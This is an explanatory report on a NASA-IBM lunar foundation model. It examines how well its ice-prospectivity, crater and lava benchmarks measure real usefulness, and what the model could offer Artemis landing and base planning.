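Scientists need ground samples to check whether the expert rules are right. NASA had already built the VIPER rover when it cancelled the mission in July 2024. According to Wikipedia's *VIPER (rover)*, NASA invited American companies in February 2025 to propose landing and operating the rover, and as of March 2026 the plan was for Blue Origin to launch it on a New Glenn rocket in 2027 for a 100-day mission at Mons Mouton.

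NASA (2024) lists four instruments for studying ice. A neutron spectrometer can detect hydrogen below the surface as the rover drives. An infrared spectrometer examines the soil, and a drill called TRIDENT brings up material from depths of up to a metre. A mass spectrometer identifies the gases that the soil releases. These measurements can help distinguish water from other sources of hydrogen and show how its concentration changes with depth, which orbital data can't do.

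NASA's drilling plan also makes the mission a better test of the map because it covers four types of ground with different ice-stability depths. These range from permanent shadow, where ice could survive at the surface, to ground too warm for ice anywhere within the drill's reach. Sampling only promising places wouldn't show whether unpromising ones had just as much ice. If the warm ground contained ice or the coldest ground were dry, the experts would have to reconsider their rules.

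Coyan and colleagues designed the map for this kind of revision and intend to adjust it in near-real time during the mission. They then hope to use the revised rules to predict ice across both poles, which would be a large extrapolation. The primary mission area is about 5 by 4 kilometres (Heldmann, Shirley and colleagues, 2026) and covers roughly 350 of the 10 million pixels in the SomBench version. Craters elsewhere may have received different amounts of water or lost it in different ways. After any revision, a version of the NASA-IBM model fine-tuned on the old scores would continue to reproduce the old rules until someone retrained it.

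The form of the ice could complicate the comparison. Cowing reproduces a diagram of possible forms, including separate chunks, ice filling the spaces between grains and a thin frost on the grains. A drill could miss a chunk half a metre away. The prospectivity score does not distinguish between these forms, although they would also affect how easily a crew could extract water. *Viper Science Operations* includes the ice's form, concentration and distribution among the mission's targets.

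Seismic measurements might help find buried ice between drill holes. *The seismic signature of lunar ice* models how waves travel through icy ground. Ice that binds grains together stiffens the soil, which makes the waves travel faster. Scattered chunks would be harder to detect because much of the soil around them would remain loose.

Other missions have tried or plan to collect similar evidence. In March 2025, the American company Intuitive Machines sent a TRIDENT drill to Mons Mouton on its Athena lander, which ended up on its side, and the drill couldn't sample the soil. *Geological evidence for extensive basin ejecta as plains terrains* names China's Chang'e-7 as another south polar mission. Chang'e-7 includes a small hopping craft designed to carry a water detector into permanent shadow. India and Japan are also developing LUPEX, a polar rover with a drill. Results from several sites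 would test the map much better than VIPER could alone, especially if some sites had the same score but different geological histories.

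## How well does it predict where ice may be?

On the ice task, the fully fine-tuned model's typical error was 22% smaller than SwinV2-B's, its clearest lead in the four published tests. The task was to reproduce the prospectivity map, whose scores experts calculated from the same eight layers the model receives. A low error therefore means the model has learned the experts' rules, and isn't evidence that the ground contains ice.

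### Measuring the error

For each pixel, a network predicts a score between 0 and 1, and a program compares it with the score on the map. Take a map of only four pixels:

| Pixel | Score on the map | Predicted score | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.04 |

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, here 0.3 / 4 = 0.075. The root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error:

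RMSE = √(0.05 / 4) = 0.112.

RMSE gives large errors more weight because it squares them, so a network with a few large errors has a higher RMSE than one with the same MAE whose errors are all about the same size.

R² compares the network with a crude guess that gives every pixel the map's average score, which is 0.5 in this example. The squared errors of that guess add up to 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.20, and those of the network add up to 0.05, so

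R² = 1 − 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.75.

A perfect network would have an R² of 1, and one no better than the crude guess would have an R² of 0.

### The test and its scores

The developers cut the polar maps into patches of 256 × 256 pixels, each about 61 kilometres across at 240 metres per pixel. They used 108 patches for training and 25 for testing. The two technical papers differ on the number of validation patches. Fraccaro and colleagues report 23, while Patil and colleagues report 24 and give a total of 162 patches, five more than the sum of their own figures.

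| Network | RMSE | MAE | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, full fine-tuning | 0.0293 ± 0.0013 | 0.0197 | 0.988 |
| The model, LoRA | 0.0330 ± 0.0005 | 0.0224 | 0.985 |
| The model, frozen encoder | 0.0357 ± 0.0007 | 0.0246 | 0.983 |
| SwinV2-B | 0.0377 ± 0.0004 | 0.0256 | 0.981 |
| Random-start control | 0.0397 ± 0.0004 | 0.0271 | 0.979 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.0439 ± 0.0008 | 0.0298 | 0.974 |
| ResNet-50, random start | 0.0695 ± 0.0007 | 0.0495 | 0.935 |
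| ResNet-50 | 0.0788 ± 0.0004 | 0.0568 | 0.916 |

All three versions of the model beat every general image network. With full fine-tuning, the lead over SwinV2-B is 0.0084, more than six times the larger of the two standard deviations, so the choice of seeds is very unlikely to explain it.

The model's lead over SwinV2-B is small compared with the improvement both networks make on the crude guess. The published RMSE and R² values imply that the crude guess would have an RMSE of about 0.27 on the test patches. SwinV2-B reduces that to 0.038 and the model to 0.029. The expert rules are also uncertain by much more than the difference between the networks. In the previous section's invented example of a fuzzy overlay, changing one setting from 0.9 to 0.8 lowered the pixel's score by 0.25, about 30 times that difference.

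An average over all the pixels also doesn't show where the errors are. The highest-scoring ground matters most for choosing a place to drill, but the developers don't report separate errors for it. In their example maps, the model keeps the edges of shadowed regions sharper than ConvNeXt-B does. This could matter to a rover team because a blurred edge might shift a promising spot by several pixels, or more than a kilometre.

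### Where "22%" and "23%" come from

IBM says that the model reduced RMSE by "up to 22%" compared with SwinV2-B. The calculation is

(0.0377 − 0.0293) / 0.0377 = 22.3%,

which uses the score for full fine-tuning. The other versions have smaller leads:

| Version of the model | Reduction in RMSE | Reduction in MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 22.3% | 23.0% |
| LoRA | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Frozen encoder | 5.3% | 3.9% |

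The lead with LoRA is little more than half the 22% that IBM Research reports. Readers could easily attribute the 22% to LoRA, because IBM Research gives the figure right after describing fine-tuning with LoRA and praising the results "despite the light touch".

No source explains the "up to 23%" in the summary of IBM's press release. It most likely comes from the 23.0% reduction in MAE on the ice task. This would fit the reports by Engadget and The Next Web, which attribute the figure to ice without naming a measure.

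### Reproducing a formula

The main limit of the test is that the target map was made from the test's inputs. Fraccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the map was originally a fuzzy overlay of the eight layers. A program that applied the original rules to those layers would have an RMSE of 0 and an R² of 1, even if the Moon had no ice.

The test counts any difference from the experts' map as an error, so the model can't do better than the experts on it. If a rover drilled at a spot with a score of 0.8 on that map and found dry soil, a network that had correctly predicted no ice there would still have an error of 0.8.

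Coyan and colleagues present their rules as assumptions, calling them "plausible relationships" between ice and the inputs. Any mistakes in the rules will carry over to a network trained on the map.

The model's predictions also add no new coverage, because all eight layers and the finished map already cover the whole of both polar regions. Scientists can look up the score for a particular crater on the existing map, and if the experts revise their rules, software can recalculate the map directly from the layers.

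The task may not need a large network. A fuzzy overlay normally works one pixel at a time, and the layers for distance to shadow and density of shadow already summarise each pixel's surroundings. If this map works the same way, a small model given only the values at a single pixel might learn the rules well. It would have plenty of examples, since 108 patches contain about 7 million pixels. Patil and colleagues write that the dataset can be used to evaluate approaches "ranging from simple baselines to multimodal models", but neither paper reports a score for a simple baseline of this kind. Without one, it is hard to know how difficult the task is, though SwinV2-B's R² of 0.98 suggests that it is fairly easy.

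### The case for the test

The test still helps check whether scientists can add new kinds of data to the model, since many future uses are likely to involve maps that weren't used in pretraining. Of the eight layers in this test, the model had received only slope and aspect as images during pretraining. It had also received ice-stability depth, but only as one average for each of the few polar tiles with that data. With 108 patches of training data, the model learned to use the new layers together with those from pretraining.

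The prospectivity map follows fixed rules, so it also avoids the uncertain labels of the crater and lava tests. Nearly all the error therefore comes from the networks, which makes the map better for comparing how well they combine layers, even though its scores may be wrong about where ice is on the Moon.

The same method could become more valuable if rovers and drills eventually measure ice in enough places. Scientists could then train the model on those measurements, using whichever layers help. They would have far fewer examples than in this test, however, because a drill hole gives a value for one spot, while every patch in the current training set has 65,536 scores.

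### What happens with fewer layers

Fraccaro and colleagues also trained the model with only some of the layers, starting with slope and aspect and adding the others one at a time. Lunar scientists chose the order, putting the layers they considered most important first. The developers did the same with ConvNeXt-B and ran each combination with three seeds:

| Layers supplied | RMSE, the model | RMSE, ConvNeXt-B |
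|---|---|---|
| Slope and aspect | 0.198 | 0.208 |
| + ice-stability depth | 0.043 | 0.061 |
| + maximum temperature | 0.041 | 0.052 |
| + permanent shadow | 0.039 | 0.051 |
| + density of shadow | 0.040 | 0.051 |
| + distance to shadow | 0.040 | 0.052 |
| + curvature | 0.029 | 0.044 |

With only slope and aspect, both networks do poorly, although they still beat the crude guess. These layers describe the shape of the ground but not how cold it is. With ice-stability depth added, the model matches the score ConvNeXt-B gets using all eight layers.

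The next four layers may matter to the experts' rules, but they barely help a model that already has ice-stability depth, because the layers overlap so much. The table doesn't rank the layers by importance, since adding them in a different order could make maximum temperature look important and ice-stability depth look almost redundant.

Curvature is the exception, reducing the model's error by 28% and ConvNeXt-B's by 15%, even though the scientists put it last. A network could in principle compute curvature from how slope and aspect change between neighbouring pixels, but the improvement suggests that neither network was doing this well.

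The model's advantage doesn't clearly depend on having few data layers. Its percentage lead is 29% with three layers and 34% with all eight. Fraccaro and colleagues find the advantage most striking with few layers, and the absolute gap is largest with three, at 0.018.

The developers trained a separate version for each combination of layers, so the results show that a team without some of the layers can still train a good predictor. The experiment didn't test a model trained on eight layers on ground where three of them are missing. It also left out the random-start control and SwinV2-B, the strongest competitor. Fraccaro and colleagues credit pretraining for the advantage with three layers, but without the control, the model's way of handling separate layers could explain it equally well.

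### How the other networks receive the layers

General image networks normally take photographs with three colour channels. For the ice test, the developers stacked the layers and supplied them as nine channels, two of them for aspect. Such a network combines all nine values in its first step, without first processing any of them separately.

The NASA-IBM model divides each layer into its own patches, here 1.92 kilometres wide, for a total of 8,192. Its transformer can then relate a cold patch in one layer to a nearby shadow in another. This takes more computation, because the transformer can relate every patch to every other, but it keeps different physical quantities separate for longer.

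Fraccaro and colleagues recognise that the way their model handles layers gives it an advantage unrelated to what it learned about the Moon. The random-start control, which handles layers in the same way but has no pretraining, beats five of the six general image networks. The exception is SwinV2-B, which beats the control by about 5% even though it receives the layers in a stack. Ordinary pretraining can suit such a stack poorly. ResNet-50, for example, has a higher error when it starts from weights trained on photographs than when it starts from random ones.

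The comparison is fair for a scientist choosing between ready-made tools, who would benefit from the model's ability to take in separate layers. But the 22% is misleading as a measure of the value of lunar pretraining, because it combines the effects of pretraining and design. A stronger test would give SwinV2-B a separate first stage for each layer and merge the results later. As in the other tests, the difference in learning rates may also have favoured the lunar model.

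The two papers differ on what input the competing models received. Patil and colleagues say a "multimodal fusion decoder" combined the features, which suggests they were merged later, while Fraccaro and colleagues say the layers were stacked at the input. As with the metre-scale crater test, the two papers give the same scores, so at least one description is probably wrong.

### Was the test ground new to the model?

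Neither paper explains how the developers divided the ice patches between training and testing. They say they kept each study area within a single set for the metre-scale crater test, but they don't say this about the ice test. If the patches overlap, some test pixels could also be in the training set, along with their correct scores.

The 162 patches would fit two nine-by-nine grids, one over each pole. In that layout, patches wouldn't overlap, but most test patches would still border training patches, and a large crater could span both. The training and test sets may also each include patches from both poles. The test would then measure how well the networks fill in scores among places they were trained on, which is easier than predicting scores for a new region. Training on one pole and testing on the other would be a simple way to test the harder task.

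The ice test patches may also include ground used in pretraining. The papers don't say whether the ice patches follow the geographic split used for pretraining, and their areas suggest that some don't. If the 25 test patches don't overlap, they could cover up to 94,000 square kilometres, or about 16% of the ground within 10 degrees of the poles, whereas the developers aimed to reserve only about 10% of the pretraining data for testing.

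Pretraining did not include prospectivity scores, so any benefit from pretraining on the test areas would probably be small. But only the pretrained versions of the model could gain from it. Overlap between the fine-tuning and test patches would be a more serious problem, although it could help every network in the comparison.

### How IBM and news reports described the result

The networks received maps but no photographs, and scored every pixel of each patch, including sunlit slopes and plains. They didn't give yes-or-no answers about craters, although IBM Research describes the task as identifying "from an unfamiliar image whether a dark polar crater might contain ice". RMSE measures how far the predicted scores are from the map's. IBM Research calls this an "error rate", which normally means the share of answers that are wrong.

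IBM's press release describes the test more accurately, since it mentions RMSE and refers to areas "with high potential for lunar ice". But RMSE is calculated over low-scoring areas too, so a network could lower it without getting better at finding the most promising places. IBM also says the model combines observations at several resolutions to predict ice, though every layer in this test had the same 240-metre pixels.

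Engadget's report explains the test best of the news coverage. It says the developers compared the predictions with a map based on a published scientific workflow, but doesn't mention that the model received the same layers that went into the map. CTV News says the model can help researchers identify "potential ice deposits", which reasonably describes its purpose but claims more than the test showed.

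The technology site HotHardware overstated the result the most. Lilly (2026), in *NASA & IBM Built An AI To Find Moon Water*, presents the model as a tool for finding water, and according to the page's description, it will "map subsurface ice reserves". In mining, a reserve is a deposit that people have measured and could extract at a profit. Nobody has yet drilled into lunar ice, and the model's scores do not estimate how much there is.

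## Can it help crews navigate, land or choose a base site?

The model might help people prepare maps for a landing or a base, but none of its four published tests covers navigation, landing hazards or the choice of a site. IBM Research suggests it could help astronauts navigate shadowed craters, but as released it can't reliably identify which part of the Moon an image shows.

### Where Artemis stands

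Artemis II took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. For the next crewed flight, Artemis III, NASA (2026) plans to send astronauts into low Earth orbit in 2027 to test systems for later landings. ABC News' *NASA adopting Apollo’s urgency to build a moon base and land astronauts* (2026) describes a two-week flight in summer 2027, in which the crew will practise docking with Blue Origin's Blue Moon lander and SpaceX's Starship. Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026) reports that NASA changed the mission's purpose in late February. NASA had not set a firm launch date by late October.

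Artemis IV is due to land astronauts in 2028, and NASA has not yet chosen between the two landers. Aviation Week's *NASA Updates Human Moon Mission Plans* gives the end of 2028 as the goal and reports that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, acknowledged a range of challenges.

Isaacman announced the Moon Base plan in March 2026. Baird (2026), in *Moon Base*, describes an outpost near the south pole that NASA and its partners will build up through a series of crewed and robotic missions. In October, NASA expected the first of these, a robotic lander carrying a rover, to launch by the end of the year. As of 2 November, it had not said where the base would go beyond the vicinity of the pole, according to Foust (2026), in *Is the south pole the right place for a lunar base?*

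Space Daily's *NASA studied the entire lunar South Pole and narrowed humanity's landing options* (2026) reports nine candidate regions for crewed landings, each about 15 kilometres across. NASA drew up the list in 2024, when it still expected Artemis III to land, so it may change. If the regions are square, together they cover about 2,000 square kilometres, less than the area of one wide-angle tile in SomBench. Mapping them at one metre per pixel would take about 7,700 narrow-angle tiles.

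### Which decisions need maps

Planners choosing among these regions need several kinds of map. SomBench contains data relevant to all of them, but the model's tests cover very little of what planners would ask:

| Question | Main data in SomBench near the south pole | What the model's tests cover |
|---|---|---|
| Is the ground level? | heights at 60 m per pixel, and at 3 m in some places | nothing |
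| Are there boulders? | photographs at about 1 m, radar maps at 90 m | nothing |
| Are there small craters? | photographs at about 1 m | six sites within 21° of the equator |
| Is there enough sunlight for power? | average sunlight at 120 m | nothing |
| Could there be ice nearby? | temperature at 240 m, permanent shadow at 20 m | how well it reproduces an expert map |

The coarser maps can miss dangerous ground. A crater 20 metres wide and 3 metres deep has walls that slope at about 17 degrees on average, which is steep for a lander with one leg over the rim. But if the crater lies inside a single 60-metre pixel of a terrain model, it lowers the pixel's average height by only about 13 centimetres. Planners need the metre-scale photographs and terrain models to see it.

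Boulders are harder to assess near the pole than elsewhere. SomBench includes a map of rock abundance based on how slowly rocks cool at night, but according to Patil and colleagues it extends only to 70 degrees latitude, well short of the landing regions. A scientist could fine-tune the model to find boulders in narrow-angle photographs, but would first have to label some, because boulders aren't labeled in any of the released test sets.

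Planners can already calculate how much sunlight a site gets from terrain heights. The SomBench map shows average sunlight over 18.6 years, the period of a slow wobble in the Moon's orbit, but planners also need to know how long each dark spell lasts. Two ridges might both be in sunlight 80% of the time, but if one has a single night of almost six days each month and the other has several short ones, a base on the first needs much larger batteries. Software can calculate the length of each night by tracing the Sun's path along the local horizon, so there is little reason to estimate it with a neural network, except to save computing time.

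### How a lander finds its position

The Moon has no satellite navigation network like GPS. A lander's motion sensors record how it accelerates and turns, but small errors add up during the flight. To correct them, the lander can compare what its camera sees with a stored map. This method is called terrain-relative navigation, and a simple version works as follows:

1. Before the flight, engineers store a map of craters or other landmarks with known positions.
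2. During the descent, the camera photographs the ground below.
3. Software uses the motion sensors' rough estimate to predict where the landmarks should appear in the picture.
4. It searches near those points, matches the pattern and calculates the lander's position from the difference.

For a camera pointing straight down, the calculation in one direction is

lander's position = landmark's position on the map − (h × x / f),

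where h is the lander's height, x is the landmark's distance from the centre of the image in pixels and f is the camera's focal length, also in pixels. Suppose the lander is 2,000 metres up and f is 1,000, so each pixel covers 2 metres of ground. A crater that the map places 500 metres east of the landing target appears 150 pixels east of the image centre. It is therefore 300 metres east of the lander, which must be 200 metres east of the target.

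Japan's SLIM lander matched craters to a stored map in January 2024. According to the Japanese space agency, it landed about 55 metres from its target, despite losing most of the thrust from one of its two main engines shortly before touchdown.

A rover can do something similar from the ground. If its estimate of its own position drifts by 2% of the distance it drives, it is 20 metres off after a kilometre. It can then measure the heights around it with a pair of cameras and slide this small height map over the stored one until the two fit best. In mathematical terms, its software looks for the shift (a, b) that minimises

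Σ [rover height(x, y) − map height(x + a, y + b)]².

The best fit between the rover's surroundings and the stored map might be accurate to within a few metres if the map has 3-metre pixels, but a map with 60-metre pixels would leave out most of the hollows and boulders around the rover.

### What accuracy a landing takes

The accuracy a lander needs depends on how much safe ground surrounds the target. If its errors are equally likely in every direction and follow a bell curve, its chance of landing within R metres of the target is

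P = 1 − e^(−R² / 2σ²),

where σ is the typical error along each axis. For a safe circle 100 metres wide, R is 50:

| Typical error along each axis | Chance of landing inside the circle |
|---|---|
| 10 m | more than 99.99% |
| 20 m | 96% |
| 50 m | 39% |

These figures leave out last-minute steering by the crew or hazard-detecting sensors, but they show why an error of a few tens of metres matters.

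Using more landmarks reduces random errors but doesn't correct a shift in the whole map. If each of 25 craters is misplaced by 20 metres in a random direction, averaging them cuts the error to about 4 metres. If the whole map is 30 metres too far east, averaging doesn't help. The lander may still reach the right ground if engineers marked the hazards on the same map, because the target and the hazards have shifted together. The danger comes from combining navigation and hazard maps from different sources.

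Patil and colleagues warn about this kind of mismatch. An uncontrolled image, one not matched to reference points, can be tens of metres out of place. Even controlled products can keep offsets of that size, depending on the processing. The only precise reference points on the surface are a few sites with reflectors that return laser beams from Earth. Map makers have also used different versions of the Moon's coordinate system, which adds offsets when users combine their maps.

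Steep ground causes further errors. When a camera views the surface at an angle, any height error in the terrain model shifts features sideways in the corrected image. At a viewing angle of 20 degrees from vertical, a 10-metre height error shifts a crater by about 3.6 metres, or nearly four pixels in a narrow-angle image.

Patil and colleagues advise users to choose controlled images where possible, compare several observations of the same spot and avoid giving coordinates to too many decimal places. One thousandth of a degree of latitude on the Moon is about 30 metres, so a fourth decimal place suggests more precision than most uncontrolled images have.

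### Why the model can't supply coordinates

The latitudes and longitudes that the model generated from a single image were often wrong by tens of degrees. Ten degrees of latitude on the Moon is about 300 kilometres. Mistakes in the layers the model generated first may have made the coordinates less accurate.

Even a correct answer from the model would be too coarse for a landing, because its quarter-degree intervals of longitude are about 7.6 kilometres wide at the equator and 660 metres at 85 degrees latitude. The coordinates also refer to the centre of a tile, not the position of a spacecraft above it.

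Fraccaro and colleagues attribute the errors to pretraining, in which the model learns local patterns, such as how a crater looks in different layers, but has no direct way to connect them to a global coordinate system. They note that this matters for any use that requires absolute positions. They write that fine-tuning could in principle teach the model to recognise locations, but they do not report trying this.

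A more promising approach would be to use the model to match new photographs to a stored map, which would supply the coordinates. The encoder produces a numerical description of each patch of an image. If patches showing the same ground had similar descriptions under different lighting, software could match a photograph to the map even when the shadows had moved. Researchers could first test this on SomBench's aligned photographs of ten much-photographed sites, which show the same ground under varied lighting. They could measure how often the closest match to a patch in one photograph is the same patch in another. They would also have to repeat the test at the poles, since all ten sites are within 21 degrees of the equator.

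Running the encoder during a descent would also be difficult. With 1,024 patches per image and about 85 million weights, it needs at least 170 billion arithmetic operations for each picture. A spacecraft computer that performed a billion a second would take about three minutes, and the lander would have moved by then. It makes more sense to prepare the map with the model on Earth. Juan Bernabé-Moreno of IBM seems to have this use in mind, since he hopes the model will help astronauts "find their way around before heading into space".

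### Low Sun at the poles

The crater tests used lighting that crews won't have at the south pole. The Sun was 10 to 30 degrees above the horizon in the wide-angle images and about 10 to 40 degrees in the metre-scale ones. At the pole itself, it never rises more than about 1.5 degrees. For a boulder 1 metre high on level ground and a bowl-shaped crater 20 metres wide and 3 metres deep, the difference looks like this:

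| Sun's height above the horizon | Length of the boulder's shadow | Share of the crater's width in shadow |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 1.7 m | 4% |
| 17.3° (average for the wide-angle test tiles) | 3.2 m | 48% |
| 10° | 5.7 m | 71% |
| 1.5° | 38 m | 96% |

In the test images, a typical crater has a bright side and a dark side. A crater near the pole may look like an almost black disc, and a detector trained on half-lit craters could miss it or confuse it with the shadow of a nearby rise.

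When the Sun is low, isolated boulders are easier to notice because one barely a pixel wide can cast a shadow dozens of pixels long. Scientists can calculate a boulder's height from the length of its shadow. If the Sun is 5 degrees up and the shadow is 20 metres long, the boulder is about 1.75 metres high. Hazards inside another shadow are a bigger problem, because an ordinary photograph hardly shows them.

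The pretraining data included few examples of polar ground. Only about 6,900 wide-angle tiles and 6,100 narrow-angle tiles have the polar layers, less than 1% of each set.

Terrain heights could help, because the orbiter's laser can measure them in darkness. The model can take heights as well as photographs, but the developers ran the crater tests on photographs alone. The released wide-angle test set includes a terrain model for each tile, so other researchers could check whether adding heights improves detection, then repeat the test on polar tiles with newly labelled craters. Polar terrain data at 60 metres per pixel would be too coarse to show craters that threaten a lander, but it could show larger ones that a rover must drive around. To find smaller hazards, scientists might fine-tune the model on images from ShadowCam, a sensitive NASA camera on South Korea's Danuri orbiter that photographs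 shadowed ground by scattered light. SomBench doesn't include any ShadowCam images.

The lighting gap would matter less if the first crew landed away from the south pole. Dinner (2026), in *Should Artemis IV astronauts actually land near the moon's south pole?*, reports that Victor Glover, the pilot of Artemis II, wants NASA to choose an easier and safer site, perhaps near the equator. Foust describes other astronauts and scientists who also think the risks of the polar region outweigh the benefits for the first landings. NASA favors the pole because it probably has ice and because the US is competing with China for a few especially good locations. For short visits away from the poles, the National Academies' *Key Non-Polar Destinations Across the Moon to Address Decadal-level Science Objectives* proposes Bhabha Crater, Mons Hadley, Orientale Basin and Aristarchus Plateau. The Sun climbs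 well above 10 degrees at all four, so the published crater tests would be a better guide there than at the south pole.

### Sharper temperature maps

IBM Research has suggested using the model to sharpen temperature maps, which could reduce the need for slow simulations. The sharper maps could help crews find ice or safer places to build, but no published test shows how accurate the model's estimates would be.

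The need for more detailed temperature maps varies across the Moon. SomBench's global map has pixels about 15 kilometres across, so a whole landing region would fit in one. Near the poles, it has summer and winter maps at 240 metres per pixel. Planning a polar base would benefit from pixels tens of metres across, small enough to show small cold hollows.

To build such a tool, a scientist could fine-tune the model on places where detailed simulations already exist. The model would take terrain heights and the coarse temperature map as inputs and learn to predict the simulated temperature of each pixel. It would have to learn to use temperature maps as images, because in pretraining it received only one average temperature per tile. The ice test suggests this is feasible, since the model learned to use a map of maximum temperature that it had not seen in pretraining.

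Distant mountains would be harder to account for. With the Sun 1.5 degrees above the horizon, a mountain 1 kilometre high can shade ground nearly 30 kilometres away, even allowing for the Moon's curvature. A 256-pixel image at 100 metres per pixel is only 25.6 kilometres wide, so the mountain might lie outside it. The terrain in the image would then not show why the ground was cold. Adding a map of average sunlight, which accounts for the distant horizon, could supply much of the missing information.

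Small temperature errors also matter when looking for ice, because a difference of 10 degrees can change the rate at which bare ice disappears about a hundredfold. To test the method, researchers could hold back simulations of entire regions, compare the model's temperatures with them and report the errors separately for the coldest ground. They should also compare the method with simple interpolation, which might do nearly as well on smooth terrain.

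### Drafting maps for experts to check

When IBM Research announced the model, it described crew navigation and base planning as possible uses but did not name any mission team that had adopted the model. The announcement's only example from a recent event was the Falcon 9 crater, which others had already located.

The model's most plausible role in Artemis is producing first drafts of hazard maps. People marked about 49,000 separate craters in roughly 37 square kilometres for the metre-scale test, according to Patil and colleagues' figures. At the same density, a landing region 15 kilometres square would have about 300,000 craters. If someone needed ten seconds to find and outline each one, a single pass would take about 830 hours, or 21 working weeks. Even an imperfect draft could save much of that time.

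For landing maps, the developers would need to adjust the detector differently than for a scientific catalogue. Planners would want a low confidence threshold, which finds more craters but also produces more false alarms, because a missed crater could tip over a lander, while a false alarm might just rule out a safe spot. They could also compare the draft map with slopes calculated from 3-metre terrain data, which may show a steep-sided hollow that the detector missed in the photograph.

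People checking a draft map tend to notice wrong outlines more easily than missing ones. As a safeguard, experts could map a few sample areas without seeing the model's output, then count the hazards it missed in each size range. Doing this in one of the nine candidate regions would show planners how far they could rely on the drafts under real polar lighting. The corrected maps could also help train the model for the other eight.

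## Does training on the Moon pay off, and how does the model compare with others?

Pretraining on lunar data improved the model's results in all four tests, but the model clearly beat networks pretrained on everyday photographs in only two, the tests on craters in wide-angle images and on ice. Other teams have built foundation models of the Moon. In the one comparison that covers several of them, the NASA-IBM model led on some tasks and trailed on others.

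### The four tests side by side

The table compares the model's best version in each test with the random-start control and with the strongest general image network:

| Test | Compared with the random-start control | Compared with the best general image network |
|---|---|---|
| Craters, 100 m per pixel | +13% | +7% (SwinV2-B) |
| Craters, 1 m per pixel | +21% | −1% (SwinV2-B) |
| Lava patches | +82% | 0% (ConvNeXtV2-B) |
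| Ice scores | 26% less error | 22% less error (SwinV2-B) |

The crater figures are changes in mAP, the lava figures are changes in IoU, and the ice figures are changes in RMSE, so percentages in different rows can't be compared.

The gain over the control is largest for lava patches, where the networks had only 100 labelled tiles to learn from. The crater results also suggest that pretraining matters more when labels are scarce, because the gain rises from 13% to 16% when the networks train on half the labelled wide-angle images. The control did fairly well on the ice test despite having only 108 training patches, perhaps because every pixel in them had a score.

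Pretraining on photographs helps too. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet beat one started from random weights by 3% on craters in wide-angle images, 9% on craters in narrow-angle images and 35% on lava patches, but did worse on ice.

The general image network closest in design to the lunar model is a ViT-B that learned by reconstructing hidden parts of photographs. The lunar model beats it by 14% on wide-angle craters and 25% on narrow-angle ones. But the random-start control matches this ViT-B on both crater tests without any pretraining, so some of the lunar model's advantage probably comes from its design rather than pretraining. Patch size may contribute, since the lunar model used 8-pixel patches in these tests and a standard ViT-B uses 16-pixel ones.

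The general image networks are also a few years old. SwinV2-B dates from 2022, and the developers didn't test newer networks trained on much larger photograph collections, such as Meta's DINOv2.

### Experiments still to run

The model differs from its rivals in several ways at once. It learned from lunar data, received lighting information and trained on two image scales together. Fraccaro and colleagues acknowledge that they have not run the experiments needed to separate these effects. Three comparisons would do most of the work:

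| Question | What to pretrain for comparison |
|---|---|
| Do the lighting labels help? | The same model on the same tiles, without the labels |
| Does training on both scales together help? | Two models, one for each camera |
| Does it matter that the data are lunar? | The same design on a similar number of Earth tiles |

If each run cost as much as the original, it would take just under three days on the same chips.

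The value of the lighting labels is especially uncertain, because the model doesn't appear to receive Sun angles during fine-tuning for the four tests. Any benefit would have to come from what the encoder learned in pretraining. A more direct test would be to give a crater detector the correct Sun angles, then wrong ones, and check whether its score fell.

Differences in fine-tuning settings could also have affected the results. In the lava test, Fraccaro and colleagues gave the lunar model's task head three times the learning rate of the other models' heads. In the ice test, every network had the same top rate, but only the pretrained lunar model had lower rates for its early layers. That top rate was three times what the general image networks had in the crater and lava tests, and it may have erased some of what they had learned from photographs.

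These settings are unlikely to explain the whole ice result. When the lunar model's encoder is frozen, its pretrained layers can't change and so need no protection, yet its error is still 5% lower than SwinV2-B's. A fairer test would try the same number of settings for each network, choose the best for each using the validation images, and only then use the test images.

The test sets are also small, but the developers could check, without retraining, how much the results depend on a few images. For the lava test, they could draw ten tiles at random from the ten test tiles, allowing repeats, and recalculate the gap between two networks' scores. Repeating this thousands of times would show how often the ranking changed. This method can't make up for kinds of terrain missing from the test set.

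### Choosing how to adapt the model

No single fine-tuning method won every test. These are the gains over the random-start control:

| Test | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craters, 100 m per pixel | +13% | +11% | −18% |
| Craters, 1 m per pixel | +21% | +15% | +2% |
| Lava patches | +78% | +81% | +82% |
| Ice scores | 17% less error | 26% less error | 10% less error |

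Fraccaro and colleagues recommend LoRA as the default. They suggest full fine-tuning for tasks with few examples, and advise users to check a frozen encoder on their own task before relying on it. LoRA's results also varied less between seeds in every test except the lava one.

There is only weak evidence for using full fine-tuning when training examples are few. In the lava test, it beat LoRA by less than the spread between runs, and the frozen encoder did just as well. Full fine-tuning had a clear advantage only on ice, where most of the map layers were new to the encoder. Unfamiliar inputs may therefore be a better reason to choose full fine-tuning than a small training set.

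In *Luniris*, an outside team (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated some of these runs while comparing the NASA-IBM model with a rival lunar model from China on all four SomBench tests. With LoRA, the NASA-IBM model had an mAP of 0.257 on wide-angle craters and an RMSE of 0.033 on ice, almost exactly the original results. LoRA did slightly better than full fine-tuning on both crater tests and on lava but worse on ice, which supports the advice to start with LoRA.

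Their paper also helps resolve the conflicting descriptions of the narrow-angle crater set. They used 63 test images from the official split, which matches the number Patil and colleagues give; Fraccaro and colleagues give 62. The released data therefore probably match the smaller, 408-tile version.

### Other foundation models of the Moon

The earliest of these models works at the finest scale. *The Moon's Many Faces* (Sander, Tenthoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that converts between four kinds of data: greyscale photographs, heights, the direction each piece of ground faces, and albedo (how reflective the ground is, regardless of lighting), so it can estimate terrain from a single photograph. In training, it turns patches into codes and predicts hidden codes from varying mixtures of data, much as the NASA-IBM model does.

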